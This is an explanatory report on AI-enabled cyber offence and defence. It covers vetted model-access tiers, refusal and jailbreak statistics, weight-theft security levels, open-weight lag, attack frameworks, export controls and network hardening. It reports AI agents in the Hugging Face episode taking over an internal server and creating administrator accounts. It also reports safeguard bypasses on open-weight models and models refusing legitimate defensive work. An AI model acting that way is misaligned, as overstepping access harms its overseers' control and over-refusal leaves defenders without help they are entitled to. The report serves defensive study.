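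OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. It has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By early September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using them, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The conditions below come from the two companies' own pages.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main conditions |
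|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Identity check, two-step sign-in, access keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | At most 75 users, evidence of past testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
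| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | At most 25 users, in-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, code review, checking patches | For individuals: age 18 or over, paid plan, identity check, physical security key |
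| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |

GTG-1002 showed that a filter reading only the request can't tell a system's owner from an impostor. These checks help by adding evidence about the customer. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent client work.

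Several of the conditions concern the customer's own security. IAPS warns that approved defenders become valuable targets, because whoever steals their login also gets the relaxed safeguards. That is why Anthropic wants keys that expire within days and will stop accepting such keys for Defense Access on 15 December, and why OpenAI requires a physical key from individuals. But Anthropic's applicants mostly attest to their own controls, so a careless firm can claim controls it doesn't have.

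Approval doesn't always cover the newest model either. On 1 September OpenAI expected to let Daybreak Blue members use Astra for advanced cyber work after the first testers, but it still hasn't done so. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but on Astra they face the same restrictions as anyone else unless their organisation has Red approval.

Northgate's IT manager could apply for Anthropic's lowest tier and might hear back in two days. He probably doesn't need to, since the ordinary models already help with reviewing code, installing known patches and sorting alarms. The programmes matter much more to whoever writes his login software.

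### Filtering the requests

A developer that checks its users must still decide which requests the model will answer. OpenAI trains the model to refuse some requests and uses separate programs, called classifiers, to screen traffic and block what looks like misuse. Staff investigate suspicious accounts afterwards.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test that helps separate the effect of classifiers from that of the model's own refusals. OpenAI sent its models requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards in place. Daybreak Blue, which removed the classifiers, raised this only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. An earlier specialist model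 had completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about it.

For this kind of work, then, a defender needs a different model, not just a lighter filter. The test provides much less evidence about everyday defence, because nearly all its requests fell outside Blue's intended uses. Its results can't be used to estimate how often a hospital's security team meets a refusal while examining malware, the figure that would settle most arguments about filters. Fewer refusals also don't always mean better work. On a test of finding flaws and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the ordinary model, apparently because some of its reports were too short.

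Attackers try to get round refusals with jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into helping. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement a little because, according to the system card, OpenAI builds such tests from attacks on earlier models, so those models do badly on them. Even with a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker who keeps trying may succeed, so the developer has to monitor activity across the account as well as individual requests.

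A developer can avoid part of the problem by not giving customers direct access to the model. Claude Security, an Anthropic product for large organisations, has Mythos 5 scan the customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access. OpenAI's partners, which include Cisco, CrowdStrike and the large consultancies, may similarly use its cyber models on a client's behalf, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that access stays with the partner.

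This is probably the best idea in the current programmes, since it helps organisations that would never pass the checks or wouldn't know what to ask. Its weakness is that a list of unrepaired flaws is also useful to an attacker, so it matters a great deal whether customers own the code they submit.

### Taking access away

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its rules. It prohibits certain activities in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Members can also lose access if they use the programme to serve outside customers without approval. Anthropic normally records members' activity so that it can investigate abuse, though some organisations are exempt for internal work.

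The controls can also shut out innocent members. If a company assigns more people to Red Team Access than its limit allows, all its workspaces lose access to the programme until it is back within the limit. A bookkeeping mistake could therefore leave the company without access during an emergency.

A larger interruption began on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all Glasswing partners. Cyber Security News reported that the company was working with the US government to investigate the disruption and restore access, and that defenders of critical infrastructure were without the models while it did so. Mythos 5 was back in use by 21 August. Partners can lose access through no fault of their own, so an organisation that builds its defence around one restricted model needs a plan for working without it.

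### Defenders whom the filters stop

The most immediate complaint is that filters hinder the defenders they are supposed to favour. Evidence of an attack contains the attacker's code and commands, so a request to analyse it can look like a request to carry out an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI admits that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work.

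The clearest documented case of models refusing defensive work during a live incident is still Hugging Face, which had to analyse its break-in with an open-weight model after commercial ones refused. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by a technology services firm, claims more broadly that models now refuse this kind of work and that some attackers plant text in their malware to provoke refusals, but it names no victim for either claim. The tactic of planting text is plausible and easy to try, but there is no public count of how often attackers use it.

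The companies reply that defenders should join the programmes, which allow incident response and malware analysis. That works only for defenders who join before an attack. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though these currently take longer. Some ARTEX attackers, by contrast, had administrator access within hours. Anthropic also warns that members may still be wrongly blocked. A security team would do well to apply now, try its usual tasks on old evidence to see what the model refuses, and keep a capable open-weight model installed for those tasks.

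### Small organisations and the companies that choose

IAPS acknowledges in *Asymmetry by Design* that restricted access tends to favour those who are already well defended. Water utilities, schools and clinics attract many attackers but often lack the staff to use an advanced model safely, so a developer that selects for competence will pass them over. To address this, IAPS proposes choosing defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security providers. Glasswing's first partners fit that description well. When Microsoft fixes a flaw, for example, Northgate also benefits if it installs the patch.

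It fits open-source maintainers less well. Volunteers maintain some of the most widely used programs, and few could meet the conditions set for corporate testing teams. Both companies have since taken steps to include them. Individuals can apply for the lower tiers, Anthropic has created a $35 million fund of model credits for open-source security, and more than 30 projects, including Python and cURL, have joined a scheme that OpenAI supports.

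OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for utilities, local governments, community banks and others with small security teams, starting in the United States. It aims to have them use it within six months. Much of the promised help is use of the company's own products. The number of flaws repaired, and where they are, will be a better measure of its value than the dollar figure. A free account also does little for a utility with no staff to read the findings. IAPS thinks the government is better placed than the developers to solve that kind of problem.

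Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that access to models has become a competitive advantage for security firms, and that Anthropic and OpenAI now help decide who gets it. Both companies also sell security products or services. A security firm that isn't approved may lose work to a rival that is. Anthropic's remedy is to let the rejected firm apply again after seven days.

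The argument for letting developers decide who gets access is that somebody has to choose and they know their models best. They have also published their criteria, and OpenAI tells customers that a contract alone is not enough to get access. But IAPS notes that developers cannot see the whole threat, since governments hold secret intelligence about who is attacking whom. Joint review, which Anthropic already uses for its highest tier, helps with that, though it does not give a rejected firm a second opinion from outside the company that turned it down.

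### Attackers who use something else

Vetting access does not stop attackers who never apply for it, such as an ARTEX user with a cheap model that lacks safeguards, and it does little to stop those who buy access from a reseller. Both companies forbid members to resell their access, which gives them grounds to close an account once they notice the resale.

IAPS concedes that restrictions cannot fully keep similar capabilities from adversaries, who can use open models just behind the leading ones, steal an advanced model or, if they are states, build their own. It concludes that developers should work harder to equip defenders. That seems right, since the months before open-weight models catch up are wasted if filters block defenders or approvals come late.

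When an open-weight model can perform a function as well as a restricted model, restricting that function inconveniences defenders but barely hinders attackers, who can use the open model. IAPS suggests that developers may then do better to promote the function than to restrict access to it. Few functions will stay in the same access tier for long, and a developer can only tell when to move one if it tests other developers' open models as carefully as its own.

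## Slowing the spread of model weights and attack frameworks

A developer controls access to a model only as long as nobody else has its weights. Anyone who obtains them can run the model without customer checks, filters or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

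An attacker needs an attack framework as well as model weights, and somebody needs the know-how to build both. Weights are enormous files that a company can keep on a few guarded machines. A framework is ordinary code, small enough to copy in minutes. Know-how is in people's heads and in published papers. A measure that protects weights well may therefore do nothing to slow the spread of frameworks or know-how.

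### Guarding weights against theft

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. Some resemble the methods used in the break-in at Northgate, such as exploiting an unpatched flaw or an exposed password. Others involve bribing or blackmailing an employee, getting a spy hired, tampering with equipment before it arrives or, at the extreme, an armed break-in. Some methods need only cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 in the real world, though not necessarily against AI companies.

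The researchers then asked which attackers could carry out each method, using the five-step scale of hacking operations that the HACCA definition is also based on. They defined five security levels to match.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack indiscriminately |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or looking for easy targets |
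| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

The levels are cumulative. At SL2 a company keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, and tracks every copy. At SL3 staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. SL4 isolates the storage and adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 is defined more cautiously than the lower levels, as a system that someone "could plausibly" claim gives protection, rather than one that will "likely" stop the attackers in question.

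In 2025 Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security at roughly RAND's SL2 for models that cross its hacking thresholds. Anthropic uses its own scale. The ASL-3 protections it switched on in May 2025 were meant to stop criminal groups and similar attackers, but not states that target the company specifically or employees with standing access to the systems that handle the weights. SL3 covers insiders, so Anthropic's goal was somewhat lower than SL3. Both policies predate Mythos and Astra, which may need stronger security than the models of 2025 did. OpenAI's encryption of saved copies of Astra is welcome, but RAND already lists encryption at SL1, so we can infer little from it about whether a foreign intelligence service could get the weights.

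RAND's experts disagreed about many of the more exotic methods but generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. The Hugging Face episode suggests that a developer's own agents should count as insiders too. In that case, the agents took over a shared server inside OpenAI and created administrator accounts, which someone trying to steal the weights might also do first.

### What an upload limit can do

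The size of model weights helps the defender, because large files take a long time to copy out over a slow connection. Suppose a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the machines that hold them can send out at most 20 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights out would take 100 days. At the same rate, a 50-megabyte attack framework would take less than four minutes, so the limit does not protect frameworks.

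The 100-day figure assumes that the thief gets the whole allowance, although legitimate traffic would use some of it. It also assumes that all data leaves through the limited connection, so it does not apply to a thief who can carry out a disk.

Two further assumptions matter more in practice. The first is that the thief can't shrink the files. People routinely store weights at lower precision to run models more cheaply. Cutting each number from 16 bits to 4 would leave 500 gigabytes, which would take 25 days to upload, though the model would lose some quality. The second is that the thief can steal from only one place. If five data centres each hold a copy and have their own upload allowance, a thief inside all five could take a different fifth from each and finish in 20 days.

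This second problem is hard for a popular service to avoid. Twenty gigabytes is roughly four billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and a company with hundreds of millions of users may well send out more than that in a day. It would have to set a separate limit for each group of machines, which gives the thief more places to steal from.

Upload limits also need monitoring. Three months of steady uploading gives defenders plenty of time to catch a thief, but only if someone notices that the traffic is unusual. RAND recommends enforcing the limit in hardware at SL4, probably because an intruder with administrator rights could change a software setting. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced early upload limits.

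### Know-how

An upload limit cannot stop an employee from describing a training method to a friend. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the RAND framework to such knowledge and found 44 ways to steal it. They call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learns the methods can train a comparable model for less, without the original weights.

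Many of the 44 routes require little skill. Even amateurs can exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or talkative former employees. The main remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At lower levels this means telling only the teams that need to know, which costs little. At the highest levels it can mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, which a company may need government help to do.

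These measures can protect an unpublished training method, but they do much less to stop the spread of know-how for building attack agents, because researchers have already published a great deal of it.

### Models that anyone can download

Attackers don't have to steal weights that a developer has published. The practical question is how soon open-weight models will match the capabilities of today's best closed models, whose weights are private.

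In October 2026, open-weight models were an estimated six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group whose cybersecurity index combines results from many tests into a single score. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that this put it between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Counting back from October to those models gives six to seven months. By October, the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and the March and April models are only five points apart, so a small error could easily shift the estimate by a month.

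The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by comparing release dates. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well as closed models from February. On a 32-step simulated intrusion, it got only as far as a model from the previous November. AISI treats the simulated intrusions as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but the difference still makes sense because a long intrusion also requires a model to keep following a plan.

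More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had stayed about the same. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On three new simulated networks, the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5 only to vetted users, but this evidence suggests that an attacker can now download a comparable model, released about five months later, without being vetted.

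Open-weight models tend to lag less in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months as of May, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. Defenders should plan with the cyber estimates, because a model can be closer to the best in writing or mathematics than in hacking.

Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at AISI's 32-step intrusion cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. Almost anyone can therefore afford the repeated attempts that wear down layered defences.

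Safeguards on these open-weight models offer little protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, all of which failed against the protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but others have found much the same. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit. Better refusals would help only a little, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

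An open-weight developer can still control when it releases the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai had given GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. But by 17 September US government testers were assessing it as an open-weight model, so the partners' head start seems to have lasted only weeks. A longer head start would be one of the few safeguards an open-weight developer can offer that users can't remove.

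Guarding the strongest closed models keeps their newest hacking abilities out of most attackers' hands for several months, but it does nothing about the abilities that Kimi K3.1 Pro already provides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Some conclude that guarding closed models has become pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that governments could no longer restrict powerful hacking capabilities to well-meaning users. He is right about any capability once an open-weight model has it, but the best closed models keep improving.

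### The dispute over distillation

A developer can also copy some of a stronger model's ability through distillation, which means sending it many requests and training another model on the answers. RAND includes this among its 38 methods. An upload limit doesn't prevent distillation, because the stronger model's owner sells the answers. The owner can instead cap each customer's requests, an SL3 measure, and look for groups of accounts that seem to be collecting training data.

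On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks as a standard technique. One American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

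Stricter policing of accounts could lengthen the lag considerably if distillation is the main reason for the Chinese companies' progress. If they owe most of it to their own research, such policing would add little delay and might inconvenience many honest customers. The United States has an interest in the first explanation and the companies have an interest in the second, so neither side's claims are enough to settle the question.

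### Publishing attack frameworks

Researchers publish many offensive agents themselves. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers that each introduced a working prototype. Researchers released the code for 21 of these prototypes (39%). Six more papers included the agent's prompts but not its code. Only four reported withholding the code or restricting access to it for security reasons. The other 23 did not mention whether the code was released or withheld, so the true share with public code may be higher than 39%.

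The researchers acknowledged in 57% of the papers that others could misuse their work, but they described a concrete measure against misuse in only 15%. Almost all described how they had protected their own experiment, for example by running the agent in a sandbox. In nine papers they had bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of those papers mentioned telling the model's developer. Only two papers noted that better models would make the system easier to abuse, even though a framework becomes more dangerous every time someone connects it to a stronger model, even if nobody changes its code. The audit counts what researchers wrote down, and some may have taken precautions they didn't mention.

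There is still a good case for publishing these tools. A company can't test its defences against a tool it can't obtain. The most common justification in the papers is that skilled testers are scarce and expensive. Security firms can also study a public framework and learn to recognise it. Capable attackers can write their own frameworks anyway, as GTG-1002 did. Martin reports the NCSC's view that the tools these agents use offer nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get.

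The individual tools may be old, but attackers with little skill or time could not previously run them together for hours. Publishing a framework helps these attackers most, and there are many of them. It helps defenders only if they have time to use it on their own systems. Northgate's IT manager could have run a framework against his login server before an attacker did, but he hadn't even found time to install the patch.

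A reasonable compromise would be to publish the results and advice on detection first, and give working code to vetted testers for some months before wider release. Security conferences could encourage this. Six leading conferences now have ethics rules and reserve the right to reject papers that break them. USENIX Security, for instance, requires researchers to describe their mitigations or list the risks that remain. These rules don't apply to people who just upload a tool, as ARTEX's developer did.

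### Taking a framework back

ARTEX's developer withdrew the code on 8 October, when the project became closed-source and public updates and support ended, according to myITforum's *ARTEX Explained*. But for *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke in late November to several people who were still distributing the code to anyone who wanted it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) similarly reported that ThreatBook discontinued the open version of CyberStrikeAI, another AI testing tool, after attackers abused it, but that independent copies remained available.

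Code-hosting sites could in principle remove the copies. Since 2021, GitHub's policy has allowed security tools with both good and bad uses, including exploit code, but GitHub reserves the right to restrict material that directly supports an ongoing attack. ARTEX is hard to judge under this policy because it is a general testing tool that criminals are now using. Removing the best-known copies would make it harder for casual attackers to find, but some legitimate testers would lose access and determined users would get it elsewhere.

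The owner of a commercial tool has more options for limiting its spread. Cobalt Strike, sold by the American company Fortra, lets licensed testers imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. Criminals pirated older versions and used them in ransomware attacks, in which they lock a victim's data and demand payment. In April 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare security group obtained a US court order against servers running pirated copies, partly on copyright grounds. In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an international operation that reported 690 internet addresses to the companies hosting them, and 593 were offline within the week. In March 2025 Fortra said the number of unauthorised copies it saw in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

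That result is encouraging, although the count is Fortra's own and some criminals may have changed tools. It also took years, and it depended on Fortra owning the copyright and choosing its customers, which made unlicensed copies illegal. The developer of a free framework has given up that control, because an open-source licence lets everyone copy and modify the code. The commercial edition of ARTEX is a closer match for Cobalt Strike, since its seller could at least refuse customers and cancel licences. For the free copies, only the action against servers could be repeated, because police and hosting companies can act against a server used in a crime whatever software it runs.

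### Export controls and the Pall Mall Process

Governments can also require a licence to export a technology. They coordinate much of this through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on common lists of weapons and sensitive civilian goods and apply them through their own laws. In 2013 the members added products that create, deliver or direct "intrusion software", which roughly means software that evades a computer's protections to extract data or take control. Security researchers objected that the wording could stop them from sharing details of a flaw with a foreign colleague, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

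An attack framework might well fall within the 2013 definition if a company sold it privately. But Wassenaar exempts software already in the public domain, which covers a framework that anyone can download. According to myITforum, ARTEX's developer works in China, which is not a member. The members include Russia and decide by consensus, so they are unlikely to close these gaps soon.

Controls on weights have the same problem. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule on exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, which exempted open-weight models. In May, before companies had to comply, the government said it would withdraw the rule. On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models and agents. The draft exempts technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter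 grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore remain as available as they are now. The draft might give Beijing some influence over later releases, depending on how it uses the licences.

The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in February 2024, deals with companies that sell hacking tools and services, such as spyware makers. In April 2025 more than 20 states endorsed its voluntary code of practice, which asks governments to regulate the companies on their territory, buy only from responsible ones, and supervise their own use of the tools. This approach only works on sellers, so it does little against a free framework. It could become much more useful if companies start selling break-ins by AI agents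 as a service, because governments could then license those companies or refuse to buy from them.

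## Reducing what an agent can reach and exploit

Northgate's IT manager can decide how much of the firm's network attackers can reach and how much they gain if they get in, even though he can't do anything about the models and frameworks they already have.

In a post on 24 November, Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, described the weaknesses that agents were exploiting, and in a second post on 1 December it set priorities for fixing them. KBY Technologies gives the order as internet-connected systems first, then old systems that nobody can maintain, then the rest of the network. The steps below follow that order with two changes. An inventory comes first, because nobody can protect a server they have forgotten about. Old systems inside the network come near the end, because replacing them can take months.

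Each step counters at least one of an agent's advantages: speed, exhaustive search, low cost or persistence. Persistence helps because an agent learns immediately from the error messages its failed attempts produce, as Faisal reports, citing the first post.

### Inventory and internet exposure

The inventory should list every service that an outsider can reach and name someone responsible for each one. KBY suggests marking any service that nobody can patch within a day. This work counters an agent's exhaustive search, which will probably include places a human intruder might overlook, such as a test site that a supplier set up years ago. The inventory has failed if an outside scan finds a machine that isn't on the list, or if an alarm goes off for a server and nobody knows who is responsible for it.

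The next step is to take systems that don't need to be public off the internet, because an agent can't attack a system it can't reach, however fast or cheap to run it is. Northgate's drivers need to reach their login page from the road, but nobody needs to reach the database's administration page from there. The NCSC suggests moving many systems behind a VPN, a private connection that staff must log in to first, or behind a central login service.

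The VPN gateway still faces the internet, and a flaw in it could expose everything behind it. The NCSC wants owners to patch within hours whatever stays exposed, and the gateway should be patched first. If nobody can scan, patch or monitor an exposed system, the agency advises owners to plan its removal and assume in the meantime that an attacker may already be inside.

Exposure tends to return, for example when someone opens a connection for a contractor and forgets to close it. The IT manager should therefore repeat the outside scan every week and look for anything new.

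### Logins, secrets and permissions

Several of the weaknesses in the November post involve logins: passwords and keys left in shared code, unchanged default passwords, and services with no login. Agents are good at finding these because they try every credential on every service. OpenAI's agents did this with the Hugging Face credentials they found in a public dataset.

For human users, the NCSC recommends passkeys, starting with administrators and remote access. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key on the user's device that works only with the genuine site, so there is no password to guess or type into a fake page. Where passkeys aren't available, the agency recommends a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app.

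Passkeys won't help with the script on Northgate's server that contains the database password. Software that logs in by itself should get its password from a protected store, ideally one that issues short-lived passwords. The IT manager also has to change the old password, because it may remain in an earlier version of the file even after he deletes it from the script. He can confirm the change by checking that the old password no longer works.

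Limits on login attempts slow down an agent that is guessing passwords. At ten guesses a second, it gets through 10,000 passwords in about 17 minutes, but a limit of five guesses an hour stretches that to 83 days. An agent can get round a limit on one account by spreading its guesses over many, so the NCSC also recommends limits on programs' access keys and on sessions that have already logged in. A burst of rapid requests that isn't slowed down suggests that a limit is missing.

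Some logins will leak anyway, so each account should be able to do only what its job requires. The login server has to look up drivers' routes, but its database account can read every customer record. If that account could read only the routes, the intruder would have gotten nothing else from it. Tight permissions make an agent's persistence less useful, because it gains less from each account it collects. The simplest test is to log in as the server and see what it can access. Permissions also accumulate as people change jobs, so a growing list of administrators is a bad sign.

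### Dividing the network

Segmentation means dividing a network into parts and allowing only specified connections between them. Northgate's login server needs to reach one database but has no reason to contact payroll or the machine that stores backups.

Segmentation mainly helps by slowing intruders down. An internal barrier may delay even a fast intruder long enough for someone to respond, and the blocked attempts can set off alarms.

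A failed network barrier is hard to notice because a firewall rule can look correct while traffic takes another path. The IT manager should test the barrier by trying to connect to the payroll system from the login server. If the connection succeeds, an agent that has taken over the login server could reach payroll too.

### Old systems and backups

When a manufacturer stops supporting a product, new flaws in it are usually never fixed. A persistent agent can return to try each new flaw as it is published, and using a known exploit takes very little effort. The solution is to replace the product. If Northgate has a warehouse scanner that runs only on an old version of Windows, it can put the scanner in its own part of the network, without internet access, and set a date for replacing it, but the plan has failed if Northgate keeps postponing that date.

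Backups come last in this list only because they don't keep attackers out. Unlike the other steps, they let the firm recover from a persistent attacker who eventually gets through, though they don't help with stolen records. The IT manager should test a backup this week.

An agent that searches everything will probably find the backups too, so at least one copy should be offline or beyond the reach of everyday administrator accounts. Backup software can report success every night for years while producing backups that can't be restored. The only good test is to restore data from them, such as the customer database, on a clean machine and time it.

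### Whether good practice is still enough

Martin reported the agency's November claim that best practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. That claim seems hard to reconcile with the range test announced a week later, in which the two OpenAI models broke into a network that followed many of those practices, according to KBY Technologies. AISI had consulted the NCSC in designing the network.

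Both findings can be true because they concern different attackers. The November claim is about incidents that organisations reported, many involving public frameworks and cheap models. Those attackers used easy openings, and closing these would have stopped them. The institute tested two of the strongest models under favourable conditions, and these models could find a way in even with the easy openings closed.

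The range also provides some evidence that hardening helps. GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few months older than the models that succeeded, failed every time. But the institute did not publish a run of the same models against an unhardened copy of the network, so it is unclear how much the hardening slowed the ones that succeeded.

The November claim covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and a quiet attack by a strong model is less likely to be noticed. The claim will also become outdated. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, and attackers who now take easy openings will then be able to look for harder ones. KBY reports that the agency already thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks. It is most worried about networks that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, or the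 Cyber Assessment Framework, a fuller standard.

Good practice is therefore still the right place to start, and would remove most of today's risk for most organisations. An organisation that a well-equipped attacker might single out should plan on its outer defences failing, and spend more on permissions, segmentation and recovery.

### Automated penetration testing

An organisation can check much of this with a penetration test, in which someone attacks its running systems with permission. Examining code finds flaws in a single program, while a penetration test can find weaknesses that combine across systems. Even if the code at Northgate were perfect, the intruder would still find a password in a script, a database that accepts it and an account that can read everything.

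Human testers are slow and expensive. XBOW, which sells automated tests, said in November 2025 that a conventional test takes 35 to 100 days from scheduling to final report and often costs $10,000 to $35,000. A firm that can afford only one test a year learns little about the security of its recent changes.

In 2024 XBOW compared its system with a tester who had more than 20 years' experience. They did equally well on about 100 web security puzzles, but the system took 28 minutes and the tester took 40 hours. Penetrify, a competitor, now says its product solves all 104 puzzles in XBOW's published set, at prices from $37.50 a scan. The puzzles are public and each is a small, self-contained application, so even a perfect score is no longer much evidence of how a tool would do on a real company's systems.

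A more useful test used two real open-source applications. The security firm Doyensec ran commercial tools from Aikido and XBOW on them at the same $4,000 price tier and checked every finding by hand. Aikido's tool found 49 genuine flaws and XBOW's found 31, but the totals are a poor basis for choosing between them because Aikido paid for the work and only its tool could read the source code. Only three flaws appeared on both lists. Each tool missed at least nine-tenths of what the other found, so a clean report from one tool is weak evidence that an application is safe.

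Automated testing may not reduce the total bill either. CodeAnt AI, another competitor, reports that XBOW used to charge $4,000 or $8,000 a test and now sells credits. It also quotes XBOW's admission in August 2026 that AI does not make testing "cheaper by default". Twelve monthly tests at $4,000 each would cost Northgate $48,000, more than the price of a single conventional test. For that, Northgate would be tested more often and get results sooner, since XBOW promises them in hours or days, with a working exploit for every finding.

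### Checking a fix by repeating the attack

A working exploit lets defenders check a fix by running the attack again to see whether it still works. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that XBOW's customers can replay an attack step by step.

In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) automated the whole cycle, including the fix. They built three office networks (small, medium and large) in an emulator that runs real firewall, switch and router software. A scripted attacker starts on a machine it already controls, then steals files, encrypts them for ransom, breaks into a second machine or smuggles data out through the system that looks up website addresses.

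One AI agent reads the record of the attack and suggests a defence. A second agent turns the suggestion into commands for the devices. A third looks for mistakes and sends the commands back for correction, up to five times. The scripted attacker then repeats the same attack, so the researchers can attribute any difference to the defence. The defence passes if fewer of the attacker's steps work than before and the machine can still reach a local computer and a website.

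The three agents used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, and produced 583 defences, of which 46.7% passed. The pass rate was 10.7% for a single agent doing all three jobs and 38.6% for separate agents with no round of corrections. Each attempt by the full team took about two minutes and cost $0.47 on average, and 98% of its runs, with up to ten attempts each, produced at least one defence that passed. More than half of the defences failed, and without the replay an administrator might have installed and trusted them.

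The pass rate varied greatly with the type of defence. These four types made up most of the attempts:

| Type of defence | Attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting which programs an account can run | 39 | 82.1% |
| Tightening permissions and logins on a machine | 341 | 63.3% |
| Separating parts of the network | 19 | 15.8% |
| Filtering traffic at network devices | 139 | 5.8% |

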